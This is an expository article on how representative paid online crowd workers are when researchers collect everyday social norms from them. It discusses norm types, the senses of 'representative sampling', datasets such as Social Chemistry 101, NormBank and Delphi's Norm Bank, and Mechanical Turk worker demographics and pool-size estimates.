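# How well paid online crowd workers represent the public when everyday social norms are collected from them

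## Everyday norms, crowd work and the idea of a representative sample

An everyday norm is a shared expectation about ordinary conduct, such as joining the back of a queue or not making phone calls at the dinner table. People rarely write these expectations down, because those who grew up with them hardly notice them. Researchers who want a machine-readable account of them therefore often buy one from crowd workers, who do small tasks for pay through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific. Some workers write short stories about typical situations, and others judge descriptions of someone's conduct. Developers then train a system on the answers, and the system tends to reproduce the workers' account of the norm.

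Crowd workers volunteer for the job rather than being drawn at random from the public, so their answers may describe the norms of people who do online piecework rather than those of the whole country. How much this matters depends on what the workers report and on what it would take for them to represent any wider group.

### Three things a worker can report

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a paper on what a robot would need to follow human norms, gives a working definition of a norm. An instruction to act in a certain way in a certain context is a norm in a community if enough members follow it and also demand it of one another. Queuing for coffee meets this definition, but putting milk in the coffee does not, because many people do it but nobody insists that others should.

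Psychologists have names for the two halves of that definition. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, call what most people do the descriptive norm, and what most people approve or disapprove of the injunctive norm. The two are easy to confuse because they usually agree, but they can differ. In one of their experiments, visitors to a hospital returned to their cars to find a handbill under the windscreen wiper. When the experimenters had strewn the floor of the car park with rubbish, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% when the experimenters had cleared the floor. Disapproval of littering was presumably much the same in both conditions, but drivers saw different evidence of how other people behave.

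A worker can also report a belief about other people's opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes a personal normative belief, someone's own view of how people ought to behave, from a normative expectation, their belief about how others think people ought to behave. Normative expectations often influence behaviour where personal beliefs do not, and they can be badly wrong. The entry cites a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords were.

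Answers about phones at meals can depend on whether people are asked what they do or what they find acceptable. In YouGov's *Phone Use* (2025), a May poll of 1,129 adult US citizens, 53% said they check their smartphone at least once during a meal with others, and 35% said they never do. In YouGov's *Screen Time* (2025), a July poll of 1,148 adult US citizens, 19% said looking at a smartphone while having dinner with family is acceptable, and 71% said it is unacceptable. The settings are not identical, since a meal with others might be lunch with colleagues, and looking at a phone is milder than talking on it. Even so, workers answering truthfully may well mention someone using a phone when they describe a typical dinner, but will probably object to it when asked for their opinion.

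Neither set of published results includes people's guesses about what others think. A worker who has seen half the table use their phones at dinner could reasonably guess that most people don't mind, but by YouGov's figures that guess would be far off. So honest workers from the same public could enter "people check their phones at dinner", "it is rude to check your phone at dinner" and "most people are fine with phones at dinner" into a dataset as the norm.

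The term "descriptive norm" also has more than one meaning. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), one of the large collections of norms from crowd workers, calls "It's rude to run the blender at 5am" a descriptive norm, meaning that it records a judgement people make rather than one that a moral theory prescribes. By Cialdini and colleagues' definitions, it is an injunctive norm.

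### Why researchers turned to crowd work

Crowd work appeals to researchers partly because it is fast and cheap. A researcher posts a task with a fee, and workers who want to do it take it up, many of them at the same time. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes one panel provider that recommended paying at least $8 an hour, or 67 cents for a five-minute survey.

The larger reason is the amount of material, since everyday norms are tied to situations and there is no end of situations. In the norm-competence paper, people said what one should do in scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms they gave were specific to the scene. Forbes and colleagues collected 292,000 one-sentence norms. A single author writing one a minute, forty hours a week, would need more than two years to match that, and the norms would still mainly reflect one household.

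Forbes and colleagues also had a principled reason for asking people for their judgements. They wanted to work from the bottom up instead of deriving the judgements from an ethical theory. Their results therefore depend partly on who they asked.

### Populations, frames and samples

Survey researchers distinguish between the target population and the sampling frame. The target population is the people whose norms a researcher wants to describe, and the sampling frame is the list from which the researcher can pick people. *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, uses the term "coverage error" for a mismatch between the two. Its example is the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine that tried to forecast the 1936 presidential election. The target population was voters, but the frame was 10 million people whose names came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, which favoured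 the well-off.

About 2.4 million of them replied, and the magazine announced that Alf Landon would win with 57% of the vote. Franklin Roosevelt won with 62%, according to *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Zhao, 2020). Zhao adds that the usual explanation, which blames the list, is disputed, and that a 1976 paper attributes the error to the millions who did not reply. Either fault can produce selection bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from those who do not on the matter being studied. Crowd work can have both faults, because people without an account on the platform cannot be sampled and people with one choose which tasks to take.

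In a probability sample, a researcher draws people at random from a list that covers the population, and everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. Langer Research Associates (2010) quotes a 1945 statement of this idea by Hansen and Hauser. Chasalow and Levy (2021) explain in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that the chances need not be equal. A researcher may draw a small group at twice the rate of everyone else and then count each of its members half as much, which works because the rates are known.

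An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up, so each person's chance of being included is unknown. Crowd workers are an opt-in sample, and so are the respondents in both YouGov polls on phones, whom the firm picked from its own opt-in panel. Langer cites advice from AAPOR, the American association of opinion researchers, to avoid claims of "representativeness" for volunteer online panels. YouGov nonetheless states that it selected its respondents "to be representative of adult U.S. citizens". The disagreement is partly about how well such panels work and partly about what "representative" means.

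### What "representative" can mean

In 1979 and 1980 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on the term "representative sampling", which they had found people using to mean quite different things. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) reviews the six uses they identified. Two of these give almost no information about a sample, because the writer is either calling the data representative just to make them seem credible or using the word as a placeholder for a method to be specified later. The other four uses make real claims, but about different things.

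A representative sample can be a miniature of the population, in which each group appears in proportion to its true size. YouGov aims at this when it weights its respondents to match adult citizens on gender, age, race, education, past vote and other traits. No sample matches the population in every respect. Chasalow and Levy recall a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a group of idealists tries to assemble a congress of all humanity. They cannot settle whether a Norwegian secretary would represent Norwegian women or secretaries, and the only perfect congress turns out to be the world itself. Someone therefore has to choose which traits to match, and matching helps only to the extent that those traits predict the answer. In Chasalow and Levy's textbook example, one could estimate the average length of people's right arms by picking people whose left arms are of average length. Few traits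 predict an opinion about phones at dinner as well as the length of one arm predicts the length of the other.

"Representative" can also mean that no selective forces were at work, so that nothing about a person, such as wealth or spare time, affected their odds of ending up in the sample. This describes the sampling procedure, and random selection is the standard way to achieve it. A sample can be representative in this sense without being a miniature of the population. Zhao's example is the US National Comorbidity Survey, a mental-health study that came as close to random sampling as was feasible. Its core sample was 47.5% male, while the population was 49.1% male, and the researchers gave the men's answers extra weight to compensate. Conversely, a panel can match the public on every measured trait and still consist of people who are unusually willing to take surveys. AAPOR's objection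 to volunteer panels concerns this second sense, since volunteering is itself a selective force, and matching on age or vote need not undo it.

A sample can also be representative through coverage, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard liken to Noah's Ark. It must include every relevant kind of person or case at least once, in any proportion. A third sense is typicality, where a few cases, or even one, stand for the rest because they are close to the average or to an ideal.

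A collection of typical stories mostly needs coverage. A researcher gathering stories about family dinners wants the long Sunday lunch, the meal in front of the television and the household that says grace. Wrong proportions do little harm as long as nobody later uses the collection to estimate how common each kind of dinner is. One worker from a small religious community can supply a story that a thousand others could not. A sample that is a strict miniature of the population might even be worse for this purpose, because a group that makes up 1% of the population would contribute only one story in a hundred. Chasalow and Levy note that a trained model may perform poorly for small groups even when the sample includes them in their true proportion.

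Each story should also be typical of its setting, and typicality is the hardest of these ideas to define. Chasalow and Levy tell the history of *Middletown*, a bestselling study of Muncie, Indiana, that Robert and Helen Lynd published in 1929. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life. They chose one with few Black or foreign-born residents, admitted that such a place was unusual, and left Black residents out of their results. Their typical town reflected an ideal more than an average. A worker asked to write about a "typical" family dinner may likewise describe the dinner that people are supposed to have.

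Estimating how many people approve is different because it depends on the sample's proportions. The sample has to be a miniature of the population on the traits related to the answer, or else come from a procedure free of selective forces. In YouGov's July poll, 31% of adults under 30 accepted looking at a phone during family dinner, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. A pool made up of those two age groups covers both ends of the range, but the share accepting phone use could be almost anywhere between 6% and 31%, depending on the mix.

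Guesses about other people's opinions fit neither case neatly, but farming offers a precedent. Chasalow and Levy describe how, from 1862, an American farming magazine and then the US Department of Agriculture relied on volunteer crop reporters, one trusted man per town, who estimated the harvest for the neighbourhood. The reporters were valuable because they had better judgement than other farmers. In the 1920s, after errors caused partly by neighbours misleading the reporters, the department asked each farmer about his own farm only. Farmers now served as examples rather than spokespeople, so it mattered whether they resembled the rest. A crowd worker is an example when she says whether phones at dinner bother her, and a spokesperson when she estimates how many people they bother. For a spokesperson, knowing about other people may matter more than resembling them.

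### Representative of whom

None of these senses applies until someone specifies whose norms the data should describe. The 31% that the poll found for US citizens under 30 is much too high as an estimate for all adult citizens. Similarly, the same pool of young workers would be skewed for describing all adult citizens but well suited to describing those under 30.

YouGov defines its target population as US citizens aged 18 and over. Readers can therefore judge the sample knowing that it excludes resident foreigners, people under 18 and everyone abroad. In a YouGov survey in Britain, about four in ten people thought using a phone at the dinner table was unacceptable in any circumstances. The questions differed too much to measure a national difference by comparing this result with the American 71%, but a researcher who pooled the two sets of answers would get a figure that described neither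 country.

A sample also represents a population at a particular time. Pew Research Center (2015) reported that 12% of Americans thought it generally OK to use a cellphone at a family dinner and 88% thought it generally not OK. YouGov's 19% a decade later may reflect a change in manners, or only the change in wording and the addition of a "not sure" option. If a dataset doesn't record when its workers answered, researchers can't even consider whether a difference like this reflects a change over time.

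Builders of norm datasets often define their population more loosely than pollsters do. Forbes and colleagues are more careful than many because they at least state a scope, the judgements of "English-speaking cultures represented within North America", but it is hard to say who that includes. It could include English-speaking Canadians, or a family in Texas that speaks English at work and Spanish at dinner. Cultures have no membership list, and the scope sets no age limit. Finding that the workers are younger than the average American therefore doesn't show that the pool is skewed, because the average American was never the stated standard. The researchers have no way to show that the pool is representative either. Had the scope been "adults living in the United States in 2020", anyone could have compared the workers' ages, schooling and home regions with the census.

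## How stories and judgements are collected from workers

Workers' stories and judgements go through different steps before they become data, and the choice of workers affects them at different points. Before this, researchers choose which situations to ask about, and that choice affects both.

### Typical stories

The story method comes from script theory. Schank and Abelson (1977), in *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*, described scripts as people's knowledge of how a common situation normally unfolds. In a restaurant script, a customer comes in, sits down, reads the menu and later pays the bill. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, asked students to list what happens in common situations, so the scripts they collected were students' scripts.

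Programmers usually wrote out a computer's knowledge of social situations by hand. In *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd* (2012), Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues mention a simple model of restaurant behaviour that needed 87 rules and a game about a school prom that needed 5,000. Their alternative, developed at Georgia Tech, was to have crowd workers write short stories and have a program assemble a script from them.

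Workers wrote 30 stories about going to a fast-food restaurant and 38 about taking a date to the cinema. They had to write very plainly, with one activity and one verb in each sentence, and use character names that the researchers supplied so that the program wouldn't have to match pronouns to characters. One story begins "John drives to the restaurant. John stands in line. John orders food." The restaurant stories averaged 7.6 of these steps, and the cinema stories averaged 10.7.

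The instructions make the stories easier to process, but they also limit what workers can report. The cast for the cinema date evidently included a John and a Sally, which left little room for workers whose own dates look different. A worker restricted to one verb per sentence can write that John stands in line, but can hardly explain that other customers would object if he didn't. In Cialdini and colleagues' terms, the stories mostly contain descriptive norms, so a reader has to guess which steps anyone would insist on.

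The program then has to recognise when two workers describe the same event in different words. It uses a database of word meanings to compare the verbs and nouns in their sentences, and it also compares how far into the story each sentence comes. Position helps to separate similar events, such as waiting in line at the cinema for tickets and then for popcorn. The program never groups two sentences from the same story, and at the start it always groups sentences from different stories if they have the same verb and noun.

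To check the program's groups, Li and colleagues sorted the sentences by hand into 21 events for the restaurant and 56 for the date. They scored the program on precision, roughly the share of its groupings that matched theirs, and on recall, the share of their groupings that it found. Precision was 81% for the restaurant and 76% for the date, and recall was 74% and 61%. These are best-case figures, since the researchers tuned the program's settings to get them. They attribute the low recall for the date partly to events that only a few stories mention. The scores measure how closely the program's sorting matched the researchers'. They can't reflect events that no worker thought of, because the hand-sorted events come from the same 68 stories.

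The last step is to put the events in order. For each pair of events, the program counts the stories that mention both (*n*) and how many of those place the first event before the second (*k*). The estimated probability of that order is *k*/*n*. Because *n* may be small, the program also calculates a confidence by adding *s* hypothetical stories whose order is unknown. If all of them had that order, the probability would be (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*), and if none did, it would be *k*/(*n* + *s*). The confidence is 1 minus the difference between these two probabilities, or *n*/(*n* + *s*).

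The program keeps an order between two events if both its probability and its confidence are high enough, and later restores some weaker ones that make the script fit the stories better. The result is a plot graph, a diagram with arrows from earlier events to later ones. Li and colleagues made their two published graphs from sentences they had grouped by hand. They assumed a second round of crowd work could make the automatic groups nearly perfect, and cite a cost of $110 per script for another team that used several rounds.

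Since *k* has dropped out of the confidence formula, confidence depends only on how many stories mention both events. If *s* is 2 and the minimum confidence is 0.4, about the level that Li and colleagues found to work well, two events that appear together in only one story have a confidence of 1/3 and fail, while two that appear together in two stories have a confidence of 1/2 and pass. The published graph of the cinema date leaves out Sally slapping John for this kind of reason. Losing the slap matters little, but the same filter removes uncommon customs just as readily.

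Li and colleagues concluded from these results that about 40 responses may be enough for a robust script. That may be true of the main events, such as ordering the food, but 40 responses can miss a minority custom or record it only once, even when the sample is random. Suppose 5% of the population would mention saying grace before eating. In a random sample of 40 people, there is a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) that nobody mentions it and a 40% chance that at most one person does. If the custom is half as common among crowd workers as in the population, the chance of one mention or none rises to 74%.

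Proportions matter as well as coverage, because the method uses the stories to estimate how common each event is. Li and colleagues define the most typical story as the events that appear most often, in their most common order. Their restaurant stories were split roughly evenly between walking in and using the drive-through. Workers who don't own cars would presumably have written fewer drive-through stories, which might have changed the most typical story. Li and colleagues don't name the platform or report anything about the workers' ages, homes or backgrounds, so we can't tell whether the even split reflects American habits or just the workers who took the task.

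### Rules of thumb

Researchers can ask people directly what they approve of. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes and colleagues showed workers a one-line situation and asked them to write one to five rules of thumb inspired by it. A rule of thumb is a one-sentence norm that joins a judgement to an action, like the one about running a blender at 5am. Workers were supposed to explain the basics of good and bad behaviour as if to a five-year-old.

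The rules had to be general enough to apply to other situations but still relate to the original one. The guidelines give the example of not tipping a cashier last Tuesday. "It's rude to be cheap" is too vague and a rule about last Tuesday is too specific, but it's acceptable to write that not tipping cashiers in retail or grocery stores is usually OK. This answer also depends on where the writer has lived, because someone from a country where tipping is uncommon might never think of the question.

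In a second task, usually done by someone else, a worker separated the action from the judgement and answered several multiple-choice questions. Some were about the worker's own surroundings, such as how legal the action is "where you live" and how much cultural pressure "you (or those you know)" feel about it. For the main question, how good or bad the action is, Forbes and colleagues told workers to record what the rule's writer meant, not their own opinion, on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. A worker who disagreed could show it only through anticipated agreement, an estimate of how many people would share the judgement.

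A label is the single answer that researchers store for an item and train a model to reproduce. Forbes and colleagues collected 365,000 of these analyses for 292,000 rules, so most rules had only one, and their labels were not the result of a vote. If one worker writes that phones at dinner are rude and another correctly records this as "bad", the label contains only the first worker's opinion of phones, even though two people worked on it.

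Two workers may write conflicting rules for the same situation, and the dataset keeps both. For a post about withdrawing a friend's wedding invitation, one worker wrote that it is acceptable if the friendship is over, and another wrote that it is "tacky". Keeping both rules helps the dataset cover a range of views, but the number of rules on each side does not show how many people hold each view, because it depends on who received the prompt and what came to mind.

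Forbes and colleagues gave candidates a paid test with a quiz on every guideline, and read their sample rules. Those who passed joined a trial group, where the researchers reviewed all their rules before letting them into the main group. Spot checks and feedback continued after that. This screening should have kept out careless answers, but it also reduced the pool to people who were willing to study long instructions and good at following them. Such conscientious people may well judge missed chores and late replies differently from other people.

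137 workers took part. If all of them wrote rules, each wrote more than 2,100 on average. A collection of this size can describe these workers' views in great detail, but collecting more rules from them would not make them more representative of the public.

Of the workers, 55% were women, 89% identified as white and 7% as Black. In education, 44% had a bachelor's degree, and another 36% had an associate's degree or some college. Nearly two-thirds had no children. Almost all (94%) had spent at least ten years in the United States, which fits the stated scope of English-speaking cultures in North America but offers little evidence about Canada. Forbes and colleagues published these figures and checked whether answers varied with workers' traits.

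Of the 137 workers, the 7% who identified as Black were about ten people, and the 6% with less than ten years in the country were about eight. Workers between 21 and 49 made up 85% of the pool, which leaves about twenty people of all other ages. People aged 65 and over were the least tolerant in YouGov's poll on phones at family dinners, and this pool could have included only a few of them.

### The situations are a sample too

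Forbes and colleagues also collected 104,000 situations. They took 32,000 from the titles of posts on r/confessions, a Reddit forum where people tell personal stories, and 30,000 from r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another 12,000 were headlines from the American advice column Dear Abby, and 30,000 were sentences from ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories written by other crowd workers. About 60% of the situations came from Reddit, and 71% from Reddit and Dear Abby combined.

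People write to these places when something has gone wrong or they aren't sure what to do. A norm that everyone knows and follows, such as joining the back of a queue, may therefore produce very few posts, although a machine would need to learn exactly this kind of norm. Forbes and colleagues note that the ROCStories sentences are generally less controversial, which helps, but they make up less than a third of the total.

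A better sample of workers would not solve this problem. A random sample of Americans given the same prompts would also have written a lot about ex-partners and wedding guests. Their judgements might have been more representative, but the situations would still have been chosen by Reddit users and people who write to Dear Abby. For the same reason, the share of rules about a topic is a poor guide to how large a part the topic plays in daily life.

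The workers also saw only the titles. From the title "not wanting to hangout with sick girlfriend", a worker cannot tell whether the girlfriend has a cold or a serious illness, or whether the narrator had promised to look after her. The worker has to fill in the background, probably from experience, so two workers with the same values may imagine different cases and write opposite rules. Workers could also skip a situation if they found it unclear, sexual or disturbing, so the coverage of awkward subjects depended partly on what they were comfortable writing about.

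### Later collections

The rules in Social Chemistry 101 later formed most of the Commonsense Norm Bank, a much larger collection of 1.7 million judgements. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) used this collection to train Delphi, a language model that judges short descriptions of conduct. It labels "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad.

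The 1.7 million entries came from a smaller number of separate opinions. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, describes how the team combined four existing datasets and made several entries from single items. From the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", for example, they made one statement for Delphi to accept and another, with "rude" in place of "kind", for it to reject. They also turned actions into questions and joined them to the situations that had inspired them. In this way the 292,000 rules from Social Chemistry 101, all from the same 137 workers, became about 1.5 million entries, nearly nine-tenths of the total.

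The other three datasets contributed everyday moral scenarios, short stories with a moral and an immoral action, and online posts that may be offensive. Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to the people who worked on any of the four datasets, so they compiled what the original papers reported about them. They describe the judgements as coming mainly from "educated, white crowdworkers in the US" and recommend collecting views from a broader, ideally worldwide, population.

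Delphi matched the stored label on 92.8% of examples that it had not seen in training. This measures how well it reproduces the workers' judgements, including any that the public would not share. The team also asked three Mechanical Turk workers per example whether Delphi's answer was plausible, and took the majority vote. They did not collect these workers' age or gender, so it is hard to know whether this group provided an outside check or mostly shared the outlook of the workers whose judgements Delphi was trained on.

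*NormBank* is a separate project, despite the similar name, in which Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) reversed the usual order by starting with a behaviour and asking workers when it would be expected, okay or unexpected. For instance, drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but not for a working barista. The 155,000 norms in the collection specify details such as people's roles and ages, the time of day and the country.

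Ziems and colleagues took 129 settings, such as a bus or a lift, from a database of common concepts and a collection of film scenes rather than from Reddit. They then had GPT-3, a language model, list the people one might find in each setting and what those people would or would never do there. After filtering, each setting had about 113 behaviours. Workers could add details of their own, but 69% of the details they used were already on the menus provided. GPT-3's lists therefore limited what the workers were asked to judge.

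The workers were English speakers in the United States with a good record on Mechanical Turk. They had to pass a test and a trial period, and their median pay was $30 an hour. The menus listed 195 countries, so an American worker could describe what people expect in Cambodia. One worker, who probably knew the tradition, marked honouring one's ancestors as normal at Cambodian New Year, while another marked it as unexpected. Even a perfectly representative sample of Americans would be the wrong group to ask about a norm like this.

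When other people reviewed a selection of the workers' answers, a majority considered only 55% of the situations fully correct. Ziems and colleagues attribute such disagreements to personal differences, including age, profession and worldview. They published the workers' answers to surveys on political leaning and moral values with the data so that others could study these differences.

Researchers can also take norms from a source that already contains judgements. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2020) used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in an American children's magazine in which Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always behaves badly. They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and labelled them by character. This replaces the views of crowd workers with those of the people who make a children's magazine, who have presumably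 thought about manners but are not a representative sample of the country.

To test their system on other material, Al Nahian and colleagues had five US workers label each sentence from a plot guide for writers and from summaries of science fiction. The researchers asked the workers whether the behaviour would be surprising, which is a question about what people do, and used the answers to decide whether it was "normative". They discarded sentences on which the workers disagreed too much, removing 38% of the plot-guide sentences and 44% of the science-fiction ones. This makes the test cleaner, but it removes the sentences whose labels would have been most likely to change with a different group of workers.

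In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) took situations from the Commonsense Norm Bank, kept those that an image generator could depict, and produced 8,444 pictures. English speakers from the United States and Britain looked at each picture and rated how acceptable various actions would be in that situation, from 1 to 5. Each label is the average of three ratings, so one person answering 5 instead of 2 raises it by a whole point.

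An AI model also helped to choose what these people judged. After each rating, the software compared it with the model's prediction. If the two were far apart, the software asked the person to confirm the rating, and if they were close, it asked for a new action to go with the picture. When asked to confirm, people changed their rating in only 6.9% of cases. But the model's predictions affected when people were asked for new actions, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that a different model might have led to a different set of actions.

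| Collection | Source of situations | Platform and numbers | Reported traits of the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot graphs, Li and colleagues | Two situations chosen by the researchers | No platform named; 30 and 38 stories | None reported |
| Social Chemistry 101, Forbes and colleagues | Reddit, Dear Abby, ROCStories | No platform named; 137 workers | 55% women, 89% white, 44% with a bachelor's degree, 94% with ten or more years in the US |
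| Commonsense Norm Bank, Jiang and colleagues | Four earlier datasets, mostly Social Chemistry 101 | Workers of the earlier datasets | Mainly educated, white and in the US |
| NormBank, Ziems and colleagues | Concept database, film scenes, GPT-3 | Mechanical Turk | English speakers in the US; surveys on politics and moral values |
| Test sentences for the comic-strip system, Al Nahian and colleagues | Plot guide, science-fiction summaries | Mechanical Turk; five workers per sentence | Based in the US |
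| MM-SCALE, Park and colleagues | Commonsense Norm Bank, with generated images | The team's own web interface; three ratings per action | English speakers from the US and UK |

Information about the workers can get lost as their answers pass from one project to the next. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant details such as a foul smell affect a model's moral judgement, using 500 situations from the Commonsense Norm Bank and 250 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. Their experiment doesn't depend on whose norms the Norm Bank contains. But in reviewing earlier work, they cite the Norm Bank as an example of measuring models against "more globally representative sets of moral values". Jiang and colleagues' own account of the workers contradicts that description.

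## Who the workers are and how they differ from the public

A person's answer enters a norm dataset only if they join a platform, are working when the task appears, meet the conditions set by the requester (whoever posts and pays for the task) and choose that task over others. Some people drop out at each step, and certain groups drop out more than others.

Small differences between groups multiply across the steps from joining a platform to taking a task. Suppose people under 40 make up 40% of the target population, are twice as likely as older people to join a platform, and, once they have joined, are one and a half times as likely to take a particular task. They are then three times as likely to end up in the sample, and they make up 67% of it. Researchers can influence the later steps by changing the conditions or the task, but they have little influence over who joins.

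### Who joined Mechanical Turk in the 2010s

Most of the evidence about crowd workers comes from MTurk in the 2010s. Amazon published nothing about how the makeup of MTurk's workforce was changing, so researchers surveyed the workers. For *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018) posted a 30-second survey every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017. It paid five cents, only one worker could take each posting, and nobody could answer more than once in 30 days. They collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 workers.

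About 75% of the workers were in the United States and 16% were in India. Canada was third at 1.1%. The Indian figure is somewhat too high because Indian workers were more willing to take this survey. Difallah and colleagues inferred this from how often the same people returned to the survey, and estimated India's true share at 10% to 14%.

Compared with working-age Americans, MTurk had too many people in their late twenties and thirties and too few over about 45. People born in the 1980s made up 40% of workers but only 20% of working-age Americans, while people born before 1970 made up 20% of workers and 40% of working-age Americans. About 20% of each group was born after 1990. These figures understate the shortage of older people on MTurk because the comparison group excludes Americans over 67.

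Pew Research Center's *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* (2016) compared American MTurk workers with all employed adults. The workers were better educated than the average employed adult but lived in poorer households. Difallah and colleagues also found low household incomes among American MTurk workers.

| Trait | US MTurk workers | Comparison group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| College degree | 51% | 36% of employed adults | Pew Research Center |
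| Aged 49 or under | 88% | 66% of employed adults | Pew Research Center |
| White | 77% | 65% of employed adults | Pew Research Center |
| Household income of $75,000 or less | 74% | 47% of employed adults | Pew Research Center |
| Median household income | about $47,000 | about $57,000 for the US | Difallah and colleagues |
| Household income over $100,000 | 12.5% | 26.5% of US households | Difallah and colleagues |

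The workers' opinions also differed from the public's. In late 2015, Boas, Christenson and Glick (*Recruiting large online samples in the United States and India*, 2018) gave the same survey to at least 1,000 people from each of three sources in each country: MTurk, Facebook advertisements and a commercial panel run by Qualtrics. They compared the answers with national surveys that used random samples and face-to-face interviews. The American MTurk respondents were substantially more liberal than the public and more likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012. Fewer of them were married or reported a religion, and Black and Hispanic Americans were underrepresented. Levay, Freese and Druckman (*The Demographic and Political Composition of Mechanical Turk Samples*, 2016) found a similar liberal lean when they compared MTurk workers with the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running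 academic survey of voters.

Religion and marriage probably matter more than party affiliation for collecting everyday norms. People who say grace, keep a day of rest or have in-laws to visit know customs that others may never have encountered. Geography was less of a problem within the United States, where no state's share of the MTurk sample was off by more than about three percentage points and the workers' home counties were about as densely populated as other people's.

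The results were very different in India. Boas and colleagues found that 47% of their Indian MTurk respondents lived in Tamil Nadu, which has 6% of the country's population, and 21% lived in Kerala, which has 3%. Only 1% lived in Uttar Pradesh, which has 17% of the population. Two-thirds of the respondents were men, their average age was 32, and their average education was between a bachelor's and a master's degree. Their average monthly income was 10,000 to 20,000 rupees, compared with 3,000 to 4,000 in a nationally representative sample.

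Boas and colleagues suggest that internet access is a likelier reason for the concentration in the south than MTurk "factories", where many people take surveys in one building. Hardly any of the MTurk respondents used a phone to take the survey, and few Indian households had a desktop computer. Some researchers had proposed the factory explanation, but Boas and colleagues found little sign of factories, since the workers lived all over the two states. The survey was also in English, which probably kept out many lower-caste Indians. A norm dataset that labels such workers "Indian" therefore mostly describes well-off, English-speaking men from the far south.

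### How many people a requester can reach

Amazon advertised access to more than 500,000 workers. Researchers have tried to check this figure with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. In a lake, for example, they might catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then fish again later. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

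The estimated population is *N* = *n*₁·*n*₂/*m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the first and second samples and *m* is the number of people in both. In April 2015, 2,812 workers took the survey by Difallah and colleagues. In June, 2,828 workers took it, including 593 who had also taken it in April. The formula gives 2,812 × 2,828 / 593, or about 13,400 workers.

Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, used a more elaborate version that allows for people joining and leaving. They combined the records of seven laboratories in the United States, Europe and Australia, covering 33,408 workers between 2012 and early 2015. The average laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in any three months, and all seven together about 11,800. That is only a few times the size of a typical university's pool of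 student volunteers.

Difallah and colleagues estimated that there were more than 100,000 workers. The main difference is that Stewart and colleagues' model treats all workers as equally likely to take part, which makes its estimate too low when some take part much more often than others. Suppose a platform has 1,000 regulars, who each have a 50% chance of taking a survey in a given month, and 99,000 occasional workers, who each have a 1% chance. A typical month brings in 500 regulars and 990 occasional workers, or 1,490 in all. About 250 regulars will appear in two separate months, but only about 10 occasional workers will. The formula multiplies the two monthly totals and divides by the number of workers who appear in both, which gives 1,490 × 1,490 / 260, or roughly 8,500 workers instead of the actual 100,000.

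In the general case, where a worker's propensity to take part, *a*, can vary, the expected overlap is (*n*₁·*n*₂/*N*) × (1 + Var(*a*)/E(*a*)²), where E(*a*) is the average propensity and Var(*a*) its variance. If everyone has the same propensity, the variance is zero and the simple formula works. More unequal propensities increase the overlap and push the estimate further below the true number of workers. Because some workers turned up unusually often, Stewart and colleagues reran their analysis without the most frequent ones, and the estimate for the seven laboratories rose only to 12,400. Difallah and colleagues object that this doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining workers still differ in their propensity to take part.

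To estimate the total number of workers, Difallah and colleagues counted how often each person had answered the survey over 28 months. Far more people answered only once, or almost every month, than would be expected from 12,000 workers who were equally likely to answer, most of whom would have answered about seven times. They fitted a curve to these counts and extended it to the people who had never answered. By this estimate, the survey had missed 78% of workers, so the 39,461 who answered came from a total of about 178,800. A more cautious method gave a minimum of 97,579.

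The two teams' figures also cover different lengths of time. The 178,800 includes everyone who was available at some point in the 28 months, many of them at different times. Difallah and colleagues estimated that half of the workers leave within 404 days. If newcomers replace them at the same rate, a pool of about 72,000 workers at any one time would add up to 178,800 different people over the 28 months. Stewart and colleagues found faster turnover, with half the workers gone after about seven months.

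Difallah and colleagues estimated that only about 2,450 workers were active and willing to take their survey at any given moment. Smaller figures like this matter more to someone collecting norms than the total number of workers, since occasional workers have little effect on a dataset if regulars do most of the tasks. High turnover brings in new people, but it also means that most of the workers behind an older dataset have left the platform. A researcher who wants to ask them what they meant, or how old they were, will have trouble finding them.

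### Who does most of the work

In Pew Research Center's survey, 63% of American MTurk workers said they usually did tasks on the site every day. A quarter got all or most of their income from it. These workers were less likely than those with other significant income to have a college degree (32% versus 58%) and more likely to be under 30 (49% versus 38%).

Researchers usually report demographics per worker, even though some workers contribute far more answers than others. If a few workers with no degree wrote most of the rules of thumb while many graduates wrote a handful each, the published table would show an educated workforce, although most of the norms came from people without degrees. In a collection like Social Chemistry 101, where so few workers wrote so many rules, the share of answers from each group would describe the data better than the share of workers.

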